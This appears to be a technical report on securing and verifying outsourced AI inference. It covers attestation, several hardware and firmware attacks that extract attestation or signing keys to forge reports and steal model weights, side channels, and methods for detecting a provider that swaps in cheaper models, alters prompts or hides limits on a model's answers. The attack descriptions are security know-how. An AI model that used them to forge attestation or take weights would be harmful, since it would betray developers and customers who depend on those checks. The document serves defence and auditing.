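Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits describes the problems as implementation gaps that other companies are likely to repeat, and thinks private AI features on this hardware are feasible. It recommends testing how a system responds to malicious inputs and misbehaving components. A customer who can't run such tests should ask for the full audit report, including the list of unfixed issues.

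### Updates that change the hash

Every update changes the hash, and a customer can approve each new hash individually, as in the contract clause for attested machines. This is manageable for a developer with its own small loader program, but hardly possible for the users of a service like WhatsApp's, whose base system Meta updates every week.

Most large services let the client accept any version in the log, so users get the update immediately and reviewers look at it later. This deters a provider that fears exposure, but it doesn't stop a malicious version from reading messages before anybody notices.

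If a release contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced, Meta may withhold the program from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. With weekly releases, Meta could have replaced it about a dozen times by then. Researchers can still study the old version and report what they find, but that can't restore the privacy of any messages it exposed.

Old versions in the log need an expiry date, just as a developer has to delete old reference values. Versions of Meta's base system expire after weeks, and its models after months. Meta can also withdraw a version early by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each signed list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest host could probably keep presenting the previous list for up to a day.

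### Logging and abuse checks inside the boundary

Engineers who can't log in to a server still need to know why it crashed, so some information has to leave the protected environment. Even a program written in good faith could easily leak data this way, for example when an error message quotes the text that caused the error.

Meta's servers export a text log message only if it matches an approved pattern. The patterns are part of the measured software, so an employee can't loosen them without changing the hash. The restriction begins when the server creates the key for its first encrypted connection and ties it to the attestation report. Before that, the server can export logs freely, which is safe only if no secrets are present yet. For logs with fixed fields, the application removes sensitive material, so a reviewer has to check the application code as well as the patterns.

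Web search can leak much more information. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent events, a model inside the protected environment writes a search query, and the server sends it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or turn the feature off. But those 500 characters are enough for a name and a diagnosis, and outside researchers can't read the model or its instructions, which determine what goes into a query.

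Abuse checks raise the same problem. A provider can run a classifier inside the protected environment and block a harmful request without telling anyone outside. Meta says it also hides the amount of traffic to its classifiers, because the size of a message could reveal the verdict. If the provider wants staff to review serious cases, the program has to send readable conversations out. An attestation for such a program is still valid, and only someone who reads the code and the classifier's instructions can tell how often it would send conversations out. A hospital should ask for a version that cannot do this, or have the exact conditions written into its contract.

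### An outside auditor's test on a developer's weights

Developers face the reverse problem when an outside auditor wants to examine a secret model. Some dangerous behaviour is easier to find in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, than in its answers. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights for this, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal its tests because the developer could prepare the model for them.

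*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a trial of a "verifiable clean room". McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote it for Tinfoil, which sells the protected environments that the trial used. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, designed and ran the audit.

The developer loads its weights and inference software into the protected environment, and the auditor loads its test questions and the code that runs them. Each side can use the attestation to check that the agreed software is running. The auditor receives the results but never sees the weights, and the developer doesn't see the private test material. Pour Demain's design lets the auditor copy activations, alter them to see how the answers change, and measure how sensitive the model is to each part of an input. Other controls limit and record what leaves the environment.

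Those controls are probably the hardest part to get right. The auditor's code runs next to the readable weights, so the developer has to be sure that nobody can smuggle weights out disguised as test results. Even legitimate results may reveal something about the model's design if the auditor collects enough of them. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may regard even the size of the weights as sensitive.

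Pour Demain ran its tools on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The protected environment slowed the run by about 33%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary inference on the same model. The inference software normally records the GPU's instructions for producing one word fragment and replays them with a single command. The auditing tool turns this shortcut off because it has to interrupt the model at each layer. Hundreds of separate commands then cross the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU.

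In another set of timings, ordinary inference without protection took 0.445 seconds and the audited run with protection took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that time came from the auditing tool, which took 1.567 seconds even without protection. An auditor who runs a limited set of tests can probably accept this delay.

The trial showed that the software works on a very large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name any AI laboratory that brought secret weights to the trial, so it didn't test whether a laboratory would trust the arrangement. The choice of GPU could also be an obstacle. Meta points out that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, doesn't encrypt the direct connections between GPUs, so a developer worried about physical access would probably insist on newer chips.

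McCann-Sayles and Verma also say that auditors can be sure they are testing the correct weights. The attestation can establish which weights the developer loaded for the audit, but the developer might give auditors a safer model than it gives the public. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish a commitment to the weights, and the servers that answer customers would have to attest to the same commitment.

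## Allowing for attacks on the hardware

An attested launch depends on the processor's encryption hiding what is in memory and on nobody having copied the chip's signing key. The customer can't check either condition. In autumn 2025, two teams of academics showed that both can fail on servers that data centres use today, with equipment that costs less than 1,000 dollars.

### Three attacks on server memory

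The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all use an interposer, a circuit board inserted between the processor and its memory modules. The attacker therefore has to be able to open the server.

They exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker watching the encrypted traffic can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. If the attacker knows roughly what a program is calculating, the pattern of repeats can be enough to recover a secret key.

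Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It works on DDR4, an older type of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device can switch from behaving normally to redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack affects AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and the chip makers responded with firmware changes. Battering RAM defeats those changes, according to the abstract of *Past the Perimeter* (TU Graz, 2026), a talk on both attacks.

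WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads the traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it costs less than 1,000 dollars with second-hand electronics. The team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment for under 1,000 dollars, compared with an earlier estimate of around 170,000. They also modified the server's operating system to control when the protected programs ran, so an attacker needs administrative control as well as physical access. A technician acting alone may have only one of these, but the provider's management can arrange both.

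| Attack | Memory | Affected processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX), AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Power to read and change SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX) | Under 1,000 dollars | The SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel's key for certifying attestations, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

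### What a stolen attestation key allows

On each server, a small Intel program runs in protected memory and holds a key that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports. Both SGX and TDX depend on this program, so its key is a single, very valuable target for attackers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a server with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it should have been fully trusted. They used it to certify their own signing keys, and could then sign any report they liked.

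A thief who obtains the certification key can produce valid attestation reports for unprotected machines anywhere without opening another server, whereas copying a hospital's prompts from memory yields only those prompts.

Suppose a provider has extracted the signing key from one of its servers and wants a developer's weights. It already knows the approved measurement, because it launches the approved software. It runs an ordinary program that asks the developer's key server for a challenge, then signs a report containing the challenge, the approved measurement and a public key of its own. The key server finds a genuine certificate, a valid signature and the approved measurement, so it sends the data key. The one-time challenge doesn't prevent this, because the provider can sign a new report for every launch.

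A provider can also use a forged report to hide a breach of integrity, for example by attesting to the model the customer ordered while answering with a cheaper one.

The GPU's own attestation doesn't fix this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor. If the processor's report is false, an unprotected program can pass along a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. Chuang and colleagues did this without having to break the GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work with no protection.

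They tested the attack on software that people were using. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, uses TDX so that users don't have to trust whoever runs a machine. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Secret, another blockchain network, shares one master key among all its validator machines. Without needing an attestation key, the researchers took a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. A developer that loads the same weights on thousands of servers is exposed in much the same way, since an attacker only has to succeed on one.

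On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from viewing a virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading the signals between the processor and the memory.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel cited a paper it published in 2021 and wrote that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel kept that position in its notice on the DDR5 attack, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does not plan any mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted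 Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The companies disclosed the exclusion in their technical documents, so a careful customer had fair warning. But the exclusion removes much of the protection customers want from the technology. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a protected environment as able to keep the cloud provider "from seeing what is being computed". The provider owns the building, so a guarantee that holds only while nobody there opens the server is much weaker than that description.

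As of late 2026, no full fix was expected soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level code a processor runs internally. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, thought it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. The consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. On servers, Intel gave up the stronger scheme so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. A large model's weights need hundreds of gigabytes, so they would not fit within the old limit. Arm has a comparable design, but Sakurai could test it only in emulation because no production hardware was available.

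Intel offers an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeons and on the Xeon 6 models with its faster "P-cores". Intel says the mode adds protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. The mode probably does little against an attacker who only reads memory traffic, and TEE.fail worked on a 5th-generation Xeon.

None of these notices announces the revocation of any keys. Revocation would help only with thefts that the chip maker learns about. A provider that extracted a key to steal weights would have good reason not to disclose this, and could keep using the key to produce valid reports.

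### An attack on AMD processors through software alone

The companies can't set aside attacks by an administrator so easily, because SEV-SNP exists to stop a malicious hypervisor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's "Milan" processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do through the server's remote management controller.

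AMD's attestation keys change with the firmware's security version. The processor derives each key by hashing a root secret repeatedly, more times for older versions than for newer ones. Because a hash can't be reversed, an attacker who exploits a known flaw in old firmware can't compute a newer version's key from the old one. A customer who insists on a recent version should be safe from a provider who reinstalls an old one. But Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to run their own code, then found that AMD had protected the root secret against reading but not properly against writing. This let them recover the secret, which gives the key for every version.

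The researchers reported the firmware flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the extraction of the root secret in April. AMD published a security brief about the flaw. In response to the extraction report, AMD relayed an internal expert's view that no action was necessary, because the attack first has to exploit a vulnerability that was already public.

That reply is hard to accept for customers who rely on attestation. AMD's earlier fix for the public vulnerability let them spot outdated firmware in the report, but an attacker with the root secret can forge that part of the report. The flaw is also in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the simplest precaution is to have the key server refuse all Milan processors.

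Most other software attacks on SEV-SNP have better remedies. Shen and Qin list several from 2024 to 2026 that tamper with interrupts, processor state or the routing of memory traffic at start-up. AMD has fixed the flaws in its firmware and microcode with updates that raise the version number, and a customer can require the new number in its policy. Attacks on the software inside the virtual machine require fixes to that software. In one such attack, the host uses hardware tables that the measurement doesn't cover, a weakness Trail of Bits also found in WhatsApp's system.

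### Leaks from shared hardware and encrypted traffic

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without reading protected memory or forging a report. Programs on one processor share its caches (small, fast stores for recently used data), so what one program does affects how quickly another runs. Another customer using the same processor can measure these differences. The hypervisor can measure far more, because it can interrupt a protected virtual machine after almost every instruction and look at what changed.

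Chip makers leave customers to deal with some of these attacks. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French government's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that vendors don't claim to prevent leaks through caches, memory access patterns or performance counters, which record processor activity. Programs can avoid some leaks by doing the same work whatever the secret is, but developers may not have written their inference program this way.

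Researchers have applied these methods to AI models. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal (2025), an attack that recovers a neural network's input data from patterns in the encrypted memory. A timeline on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a similar attack from 2024 that extracted model weights. On processors that support it, AMD's ciphertext hiding should make such attacks harder for a hypervisor to carry out. Renting a whole machine keeps other customers off it, but the provider may still control the firmware and the management controller.

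The provider also carries all the customer's network traffic. Encryption conceals the content of a message but usually not its length, because common methods add a fixed number of bytes. Suppose a hospital's program uses a model to classify tissue reports, and the model returns only the word "benign" or "malignant". The encrypted reply is three bytes longer when the answer is "malignant", so anyone who can see the traffic could infer the diagnosis without a key.

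Chat services can leak more if they send each token as the model produces it. An observer can then estimate word lengths from the message sizes and see from the gaps between messages how long each token took. This would rarely reveal the exact text, but it may be enough to guess the topic. Response times can also leak information between customers if a service stores its work on the opening of one customer's prompt and reuses it for another's. An unusually quick reply then suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

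The customer can ask the provider to pad every message to a standard size, send tokens in batches at regular intervals, and never share stored work between customers. Padding uses extra bandwidth and batching makes replies look slower, but a hospital that classifies reports can easily tolerate both. The customer can't tell from an attestation whether the service takes these measures unless somebody has read the measured code.

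### ANSSI's position

ANSSI published its paper on 1 October 2025, about four weeks before Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail. It had already concluded that the technology is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. Its advice depends on which of four attackers the customer has in mind:

- **Another customer on the same machine.** Ordinary virtual machines should give adequate protection. ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines as an additional layer.
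- **A malicious administrator.** Protected environments are the only hardware defence on the market, but the customer must attest all the software and harden it against the host.
- **Someone with physical access, including the provider.** The customer should choose a provider it trusts or use its own hardware in a secured building.
- **The chip maker or its suppliers.** The technology assumes that they are honest and that nobody has compromised or coerced them.

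ANSSI doubts that customers can meet its conditions for protection against a malicious administrator. To rule out altered code, a customer has to check every stage of start-up, and ANSSI found this impossible on the confidential virtual machines cloud companies were offering. Providers often don't let customers review the start-up program or virtual TPM. A customer can avoid these limits by renting a whole physical machine, but this takes expert engineers.

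ANSSI adds that a customer who uploads its own keys to the provider's key service still has to trust the provider to use them as instructed. If the key server is elsewhere, the service can stop when the key server, the provider or the connection between them fails.

The agency also points out that nobody had evaluated any of these server technologies under Common Criteria, the international scheme for security products, and that no evaluation profile existed for this kind of use. The technology on its own doesn't satisfy the section on foreign laws in SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud providers, so a French customer of an American cloud can't rely on encrypted memory alone to keep American authorities out.

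ANSSI still calls a confidential virtual machine "a net benefit in most cases", because it makes direct reading of memory and leaks between customers harder. This judgement seems fair, and the attacks published that October support it. Such a machine is a useful second barrier for customers who have ruled out the provider as an adversary, but those who fear the provider shouldn't rely on it alone.

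### Evidence of where a machine is

The remaining protection is the physical security that stops people from opening the servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, TEE.fail takes 15 minutes with prepared equipment. Strangers can't walk into a data centre run by Google, Amazon or Microsoft and attach devices to the memory. The post calls this protection reasonable to rely on, but adds that one insider with brief access could carry out the attack.

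An ordinary attestation identifies the running code but not the building it runs in, so a dishonest company could claim to use a large cloud's data centre while keeping the server in a garage. Sakurai compares several ways to check a server's location, most of which use the chip's unique number.

In Sakurai's own design, the organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate containing that number. The customer checks the attestation in the usual way, then checks that its number matches one of the organisation's certificates. This also catches many forged reports. Intel's certificate for a stolen key identifies the chip it came from, so a report signed with a key from the garage carries the number of the garage's server. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

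Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD lets registered companies, mainly cloud providers, sign reports with a company-specific key, but this works only on AMD machines. On Milan, the security of this key depends on the keys that Shen and Qin broke, so it is probably not safe to rely on there.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying the protected environment to a TPM on the host machine, whose key the cloud company certifies. Checking the TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds and exposes the customer to any flaws in the TPM. The separate Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register that matches chip numbers to physical locations. Its members confirm locations in various ways, including in-person visits, and vote on each new entry. This costs much more than a certificate, but it is the only one of these methods in which outsiders check the owner's claims.

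The other schemes establish who owns a machine and assume that the owner is honest. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers. If a provider's management extracts the key from a server on its own list, every report forged with that key will carry an approved number and pass the check.

For that reason, *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design that lets a developer prove facts about its software without revealing the software, would place the machines with a neutral company that has no reason to attack either side. It suggests the large clouds, whose data centres are tightly controlled and often in undisclosed locations. A cloud company that sells its own AI models is hardly neutral toward a rival developer, though it is neutral toward many other customers.

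### Which customers need to worry about custody

The developer with secret weights has the most at stake. An attacker could justify spending far more than 1,000 dollars on equipment to steal weights worth 100 million dollars, and the provider's executives can send both a technician and an administrator. The developer usually knows which building its machines are in, so a certificate of ownership adds little. It needs control over who can touch the machines. It could put the servers in a locked cage with its own cameras and seals, and have its own staff present whenever someone opens one. Anthropic's 2025 design relied on its compute providers to control physical access.

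An unexpected shutdown can also be a sign of tampering, since somebody who inserts a device next to the memory normally has to turn the server off. The developer can set its key server to accept only chips on a fixed list, and to refuse any machine that has been offline without explanation until the developer's staff have inspected it. Theft would still be possible, but the thief would have to get past those staff.

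For the hospital, where the server is kept matters more than who looks after it day to day, because rogue administrators and intruders mostly work remotely. To attack the hardware in a well-run data centre, they would also need someone at the server, and patient records are seldom worth the trouble. The risk grows if the hospital rents from a small reseller or a marketplace where almost anyone can offer a GPU. The hospital should then insist on evidence that the machine belongs to a named company with a secured building. Wherever the machine is, the hospital's client software should reject outdated firmware and Milan processors.

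A firm that buys answers through an API can't inspect the building and usually can't check the attestation. ANSSI advises treating a provider-run "confidential" service with the same caution as the ordinary version because, it says, customers can never meaningfully attest it. A service such as Cohere's partly meets this objection because its client checks the attestation itself. Physical theft of one firm's prompts is unlikely, so the firm can reasonably settle for asking its seller which companies host the model, who may open the servers, and whether the seller's own contract requires the host to report it.

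## Checking a sample of the provider's results

Attestation shows a customer which software a machine ran, but someone who steals the right key can forge it, and many accelerators don't offer it. A customer who mainly cares about correct answers can check some of the answers instead. These checks protect integrity but not confidentiality.

### How the wrong model could end up answering

A provider that sells answers from a large model can save money by producing them more cheaply. It can store each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, or remove some weights. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) add in *TOPLOC* that a provider could insert a hidden system prompt to steer replies toward its commercial goals. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines partial substitution, in which the provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model but bills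 every request at the full price. A customer can't detect this from any single answer.

Tests also catch honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 had only a 61% to 72% match with a reference version, on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. It also cites a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic took weeks to notice the bug.

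### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several safeguards. When a request touched on hacking or dangerous biology, a less capable model answered and the user saw a notice. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic wrote in the original system card that Fable 5 would still answer, without falling back to another model, but less effectively. It also wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", a passage Willison (2026) quoted the day after the release.

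According to the research group Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the methods that Anthropic listed in the card included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations while it ran, and adding a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

Many AI researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards so that it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

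Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms the change in a log entry dated 11 June and describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has turned on automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch.

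Anthropic owns the model, so this wasn't a hosting company cheating a developer. Anthropic had also disclosed the limits, though in a system card of more than 300 pages that most customers will never read. But the episode shows that checking the weights isn't enough, because a changed prompt can make the answers worse while a hash of the weights, or a commitment to them, still matches.

Forethought argues that a company could make such changes without disclosing them and aim them at one political group or person. It doesn't name a company that has done so. It suggests that AI companies pledge not to alter answers this way, with outside verification to follow later.

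### Why the same request gives different numbers

If the weights are public, a client can check a reply by running the same request on a trusted copy of the model, but the two replies will often differ even when the provider is honest.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size (how many requests the server processes together), which changes with traffic.

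These differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies.

Engineers can remove the variation by forcing a fixed order of operations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that custom GPU routines that return the same result for any batch size reduced one laboratory's throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek claims a minimal slowdown for the routines in its V4 models.

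Cankaya proposes leaving the inference software unmodified and logging the batch size, which adds one number per computation step. He found that the software gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size all matched. The exception was a routine for some compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

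In his tests, the content of the other requests in a batch didn't change a request's result, so a checker wouldn't have to see other customers' data. He also reproduced the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor for a small model with 4 billion weights, so a checker may not need the provider's type of GPU. If the approach works for large commercial services, a check would pass only if the results matched exactly, whereas most methods so far accept small differences and look for ones too large to come from rounding.

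### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, has the provider send a short fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. They noticed that rounding mostly disturbs small activations, while the largest ones come out nearly the same on any hardware. After every 32 new tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them in the coefficients of a polynomial, which take up 258 bytes. Storing the activations in full would take 262 kilobytes for the model they tested, about 1,000 times as much.

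The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the largest activations with the fingerprint. This is much quicker than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once. The fingerprint passes if the number of large mismatches and the average size of the small ones are both below fixed limits.

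Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights. They reported that it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and accepted every honest run, including runs on different GPUs and software. Karvonen and colleagues later found that its fixed limits don't reliably catch subtler changes such as mild compression, so customers should set limits for the exact model they use.

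A fingerprint shows that the model read the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, then run the promised model over the finished text to get a genuine fingerprint. This would save money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the promised model anyway removes the incentive. By their own figures, reading a text is three to five times as efficient as generating it. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run as the promised one, the fraud costs 30% to 43% as much as honest service (10% plus a fifth to a third).

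### Replaying the answer with the same random seed

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software usually adds some random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature is a setting that controls how random the replies are. The randomness comes from a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the customer sets the seed, a checker can recreate the sequence and work out which token the provider should have picked.

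Suppose the checker calculates totals of 5.3 for "benign" and 5.0 for "malignant", but the provider returned "malignant", a gap of 0.3. Rounding can flip the order of two nearly tied tokens, so one small gap is weak evidence of cheating. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from honest runs. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a provider can cheat very little without widening the average gap.

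The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. It measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered runs. It limited false alarms to 1%. For 4-bit compression, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 output tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

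The same paper introduces Activation-DiFR, in which the provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint. The method needs no shared seed. It detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens, using 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for high-stakes uses.

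Customers can try Token-DiFR without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, because the software then adds no noise and the checker doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several companies that host a Llama model. They warn that a dishonest provider could serve the right model when the temperature is zero and a different one otherwise. Checking ordinary requests requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to use a known method of choosing tokens.

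### Comparing several providers

Training is harder to check than inference. A provider might stop early and return a half-trained model, or tamper with the data to plant a backdoor. The checker has no output text to read, so someone has to repeat the work to confirm the result.

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the customer sends the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all return the same one. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the customer, finds out who is wrong without redoing the job.

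Both providers save hashes of the model at set points during training. The referee compares the two lists and finds the interval in which they first differ. The providers re-run that interval, saving hashes more often, and repeat this until the referee finds the exact training step where the results first differ. Each provider then sends a hash for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, and runs that operation itself.

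With 20 saved points at each level, a provider has to re-run less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. For a model with 8 billion weights, the saved points take up a few hundred gigabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The same procedure works for inference, where the referee starts by finding the first inference step on which the providers disagree.

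Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. It fails if all of them collude or independently take exactly the same shortcut. Honest providers' results have to match bit for bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes different NVIDIA GPUs add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, both training and inference took about 60% longer on a model with a billion weights. A customer using two providers therefore pays for roughly 3.2 times the ordinary computation (2 × 1.6).

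Giving the data and weights to two providers also weakens confidentiality, because it doubles the number of companies that could copy a secret model. Verde makes most sense for training on public data, or for work where a wrong result would be worse than a leak.

### What the checker must hold

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the checker needs | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
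| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | A fingerprint with the answers | Weights, complete input, answer | Text that another model wrote |
| Token-DiFR | Answers produced with the customer's seed | Weights, complete input, answer, seed, method of choosing tokens | Very small changes, especially on unfamiliar hardware |
| Verde | Hashes of intermediate results | Starting weights, data, exact program, a second provider | A shortcut that all providers share |
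| Comparing text | Only the answers | Many sample answers known to come from the right model | Mild compression, rare substitution |

The complete input includes any system prompt. If the provider secretly adds one, the checker's replay starts from different text and its results don't match the provider's.

The hospital that uses an open-weight model can get everything it needs to replay requests. If it lacks a machine large enough to run the model, it can rent one for an hour from another company. It shouldn't send patient records to a second company just to check the first, so it can invent patient notes, mix them with the real requests and replay only the invented ones. These notes have to look real, or the provider could recognise them.

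The developer has the model's weights and can check any company that runs them, but a firm that buys answers through an API doesn't have the weights and usually doesn't have the full system prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods depend on access to activations or on a cooperative provider, and hosted services rarely offer either.

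If the firm buys a closed model through a reseller, it can still compare text by sending the same questions to the developer's official service and checking whether the answers follow the same pattern. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints this way for models including Claude and GPT. This may expose a dishonest reseller, but it doesn't protect the firm against the developer, whose own service is the reference.

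The results of text comparison vary. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a method that estimates what share of a service's answers come from another model. After 80 requests, the estimate was 0.53 when a different model had answered everything, and 0.04 when the right model had run at a slightly different temperature. The method distinguished the two cases, but its estimate in the first was far too low.

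The researchers also compared companies that offered the same model at different numerical precision, using eight samples at a time. They could tell the versions of one large Qwen model apart perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) but did poorly with a DeepSeek model (0.67). The versions ran at different companies, so other differences between the services may have made them easier to tell apart.

A firm that needs stronger assurance can ask the seller to let an independent auditor hold the model's weights and rerun a sample of requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the seller instead commit to its weights and show how far each sampled answer deviates from what they would produce, but this requires cryptographic proofs.

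### How many answers to check

Suppose the provider substitutes a fraction *f* of its answers, and the customer checks *k* answers picked at random. If a check always recognises a substitute, the chance that one check finds nothing is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *k* checks find nothing is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one substitute is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the provider substitutes 1% of the answers and the customer checks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 0.95. If the provider substitutes a fraction *f* of the answers, the customer needs about 3 ÷ *f* checks to reach 95%. The total number of answers hardly matters unless the customer checks a large part of them. If it checks 300 different answers out of only 1,000, the chance rises to 0.97.

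If each check recognises only half of the substitutes, perhaps because many answers are short, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or 0.78. The customer should also score each answer separately, because a 1% share of bad answers would barely change a batch average. Karvonen and colleagues' figures are for batches in which every token came from the altered model, so they don't show how well a batch average would detect a smaller share.

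Checking costs little once the model is running. If the 300 answers average 300 tokens each, the checker has to process 90,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues give a typical price of a few dollars per million tokens, so this would cost less than a dollar. Renting the machine and setting up the software will cost much more.

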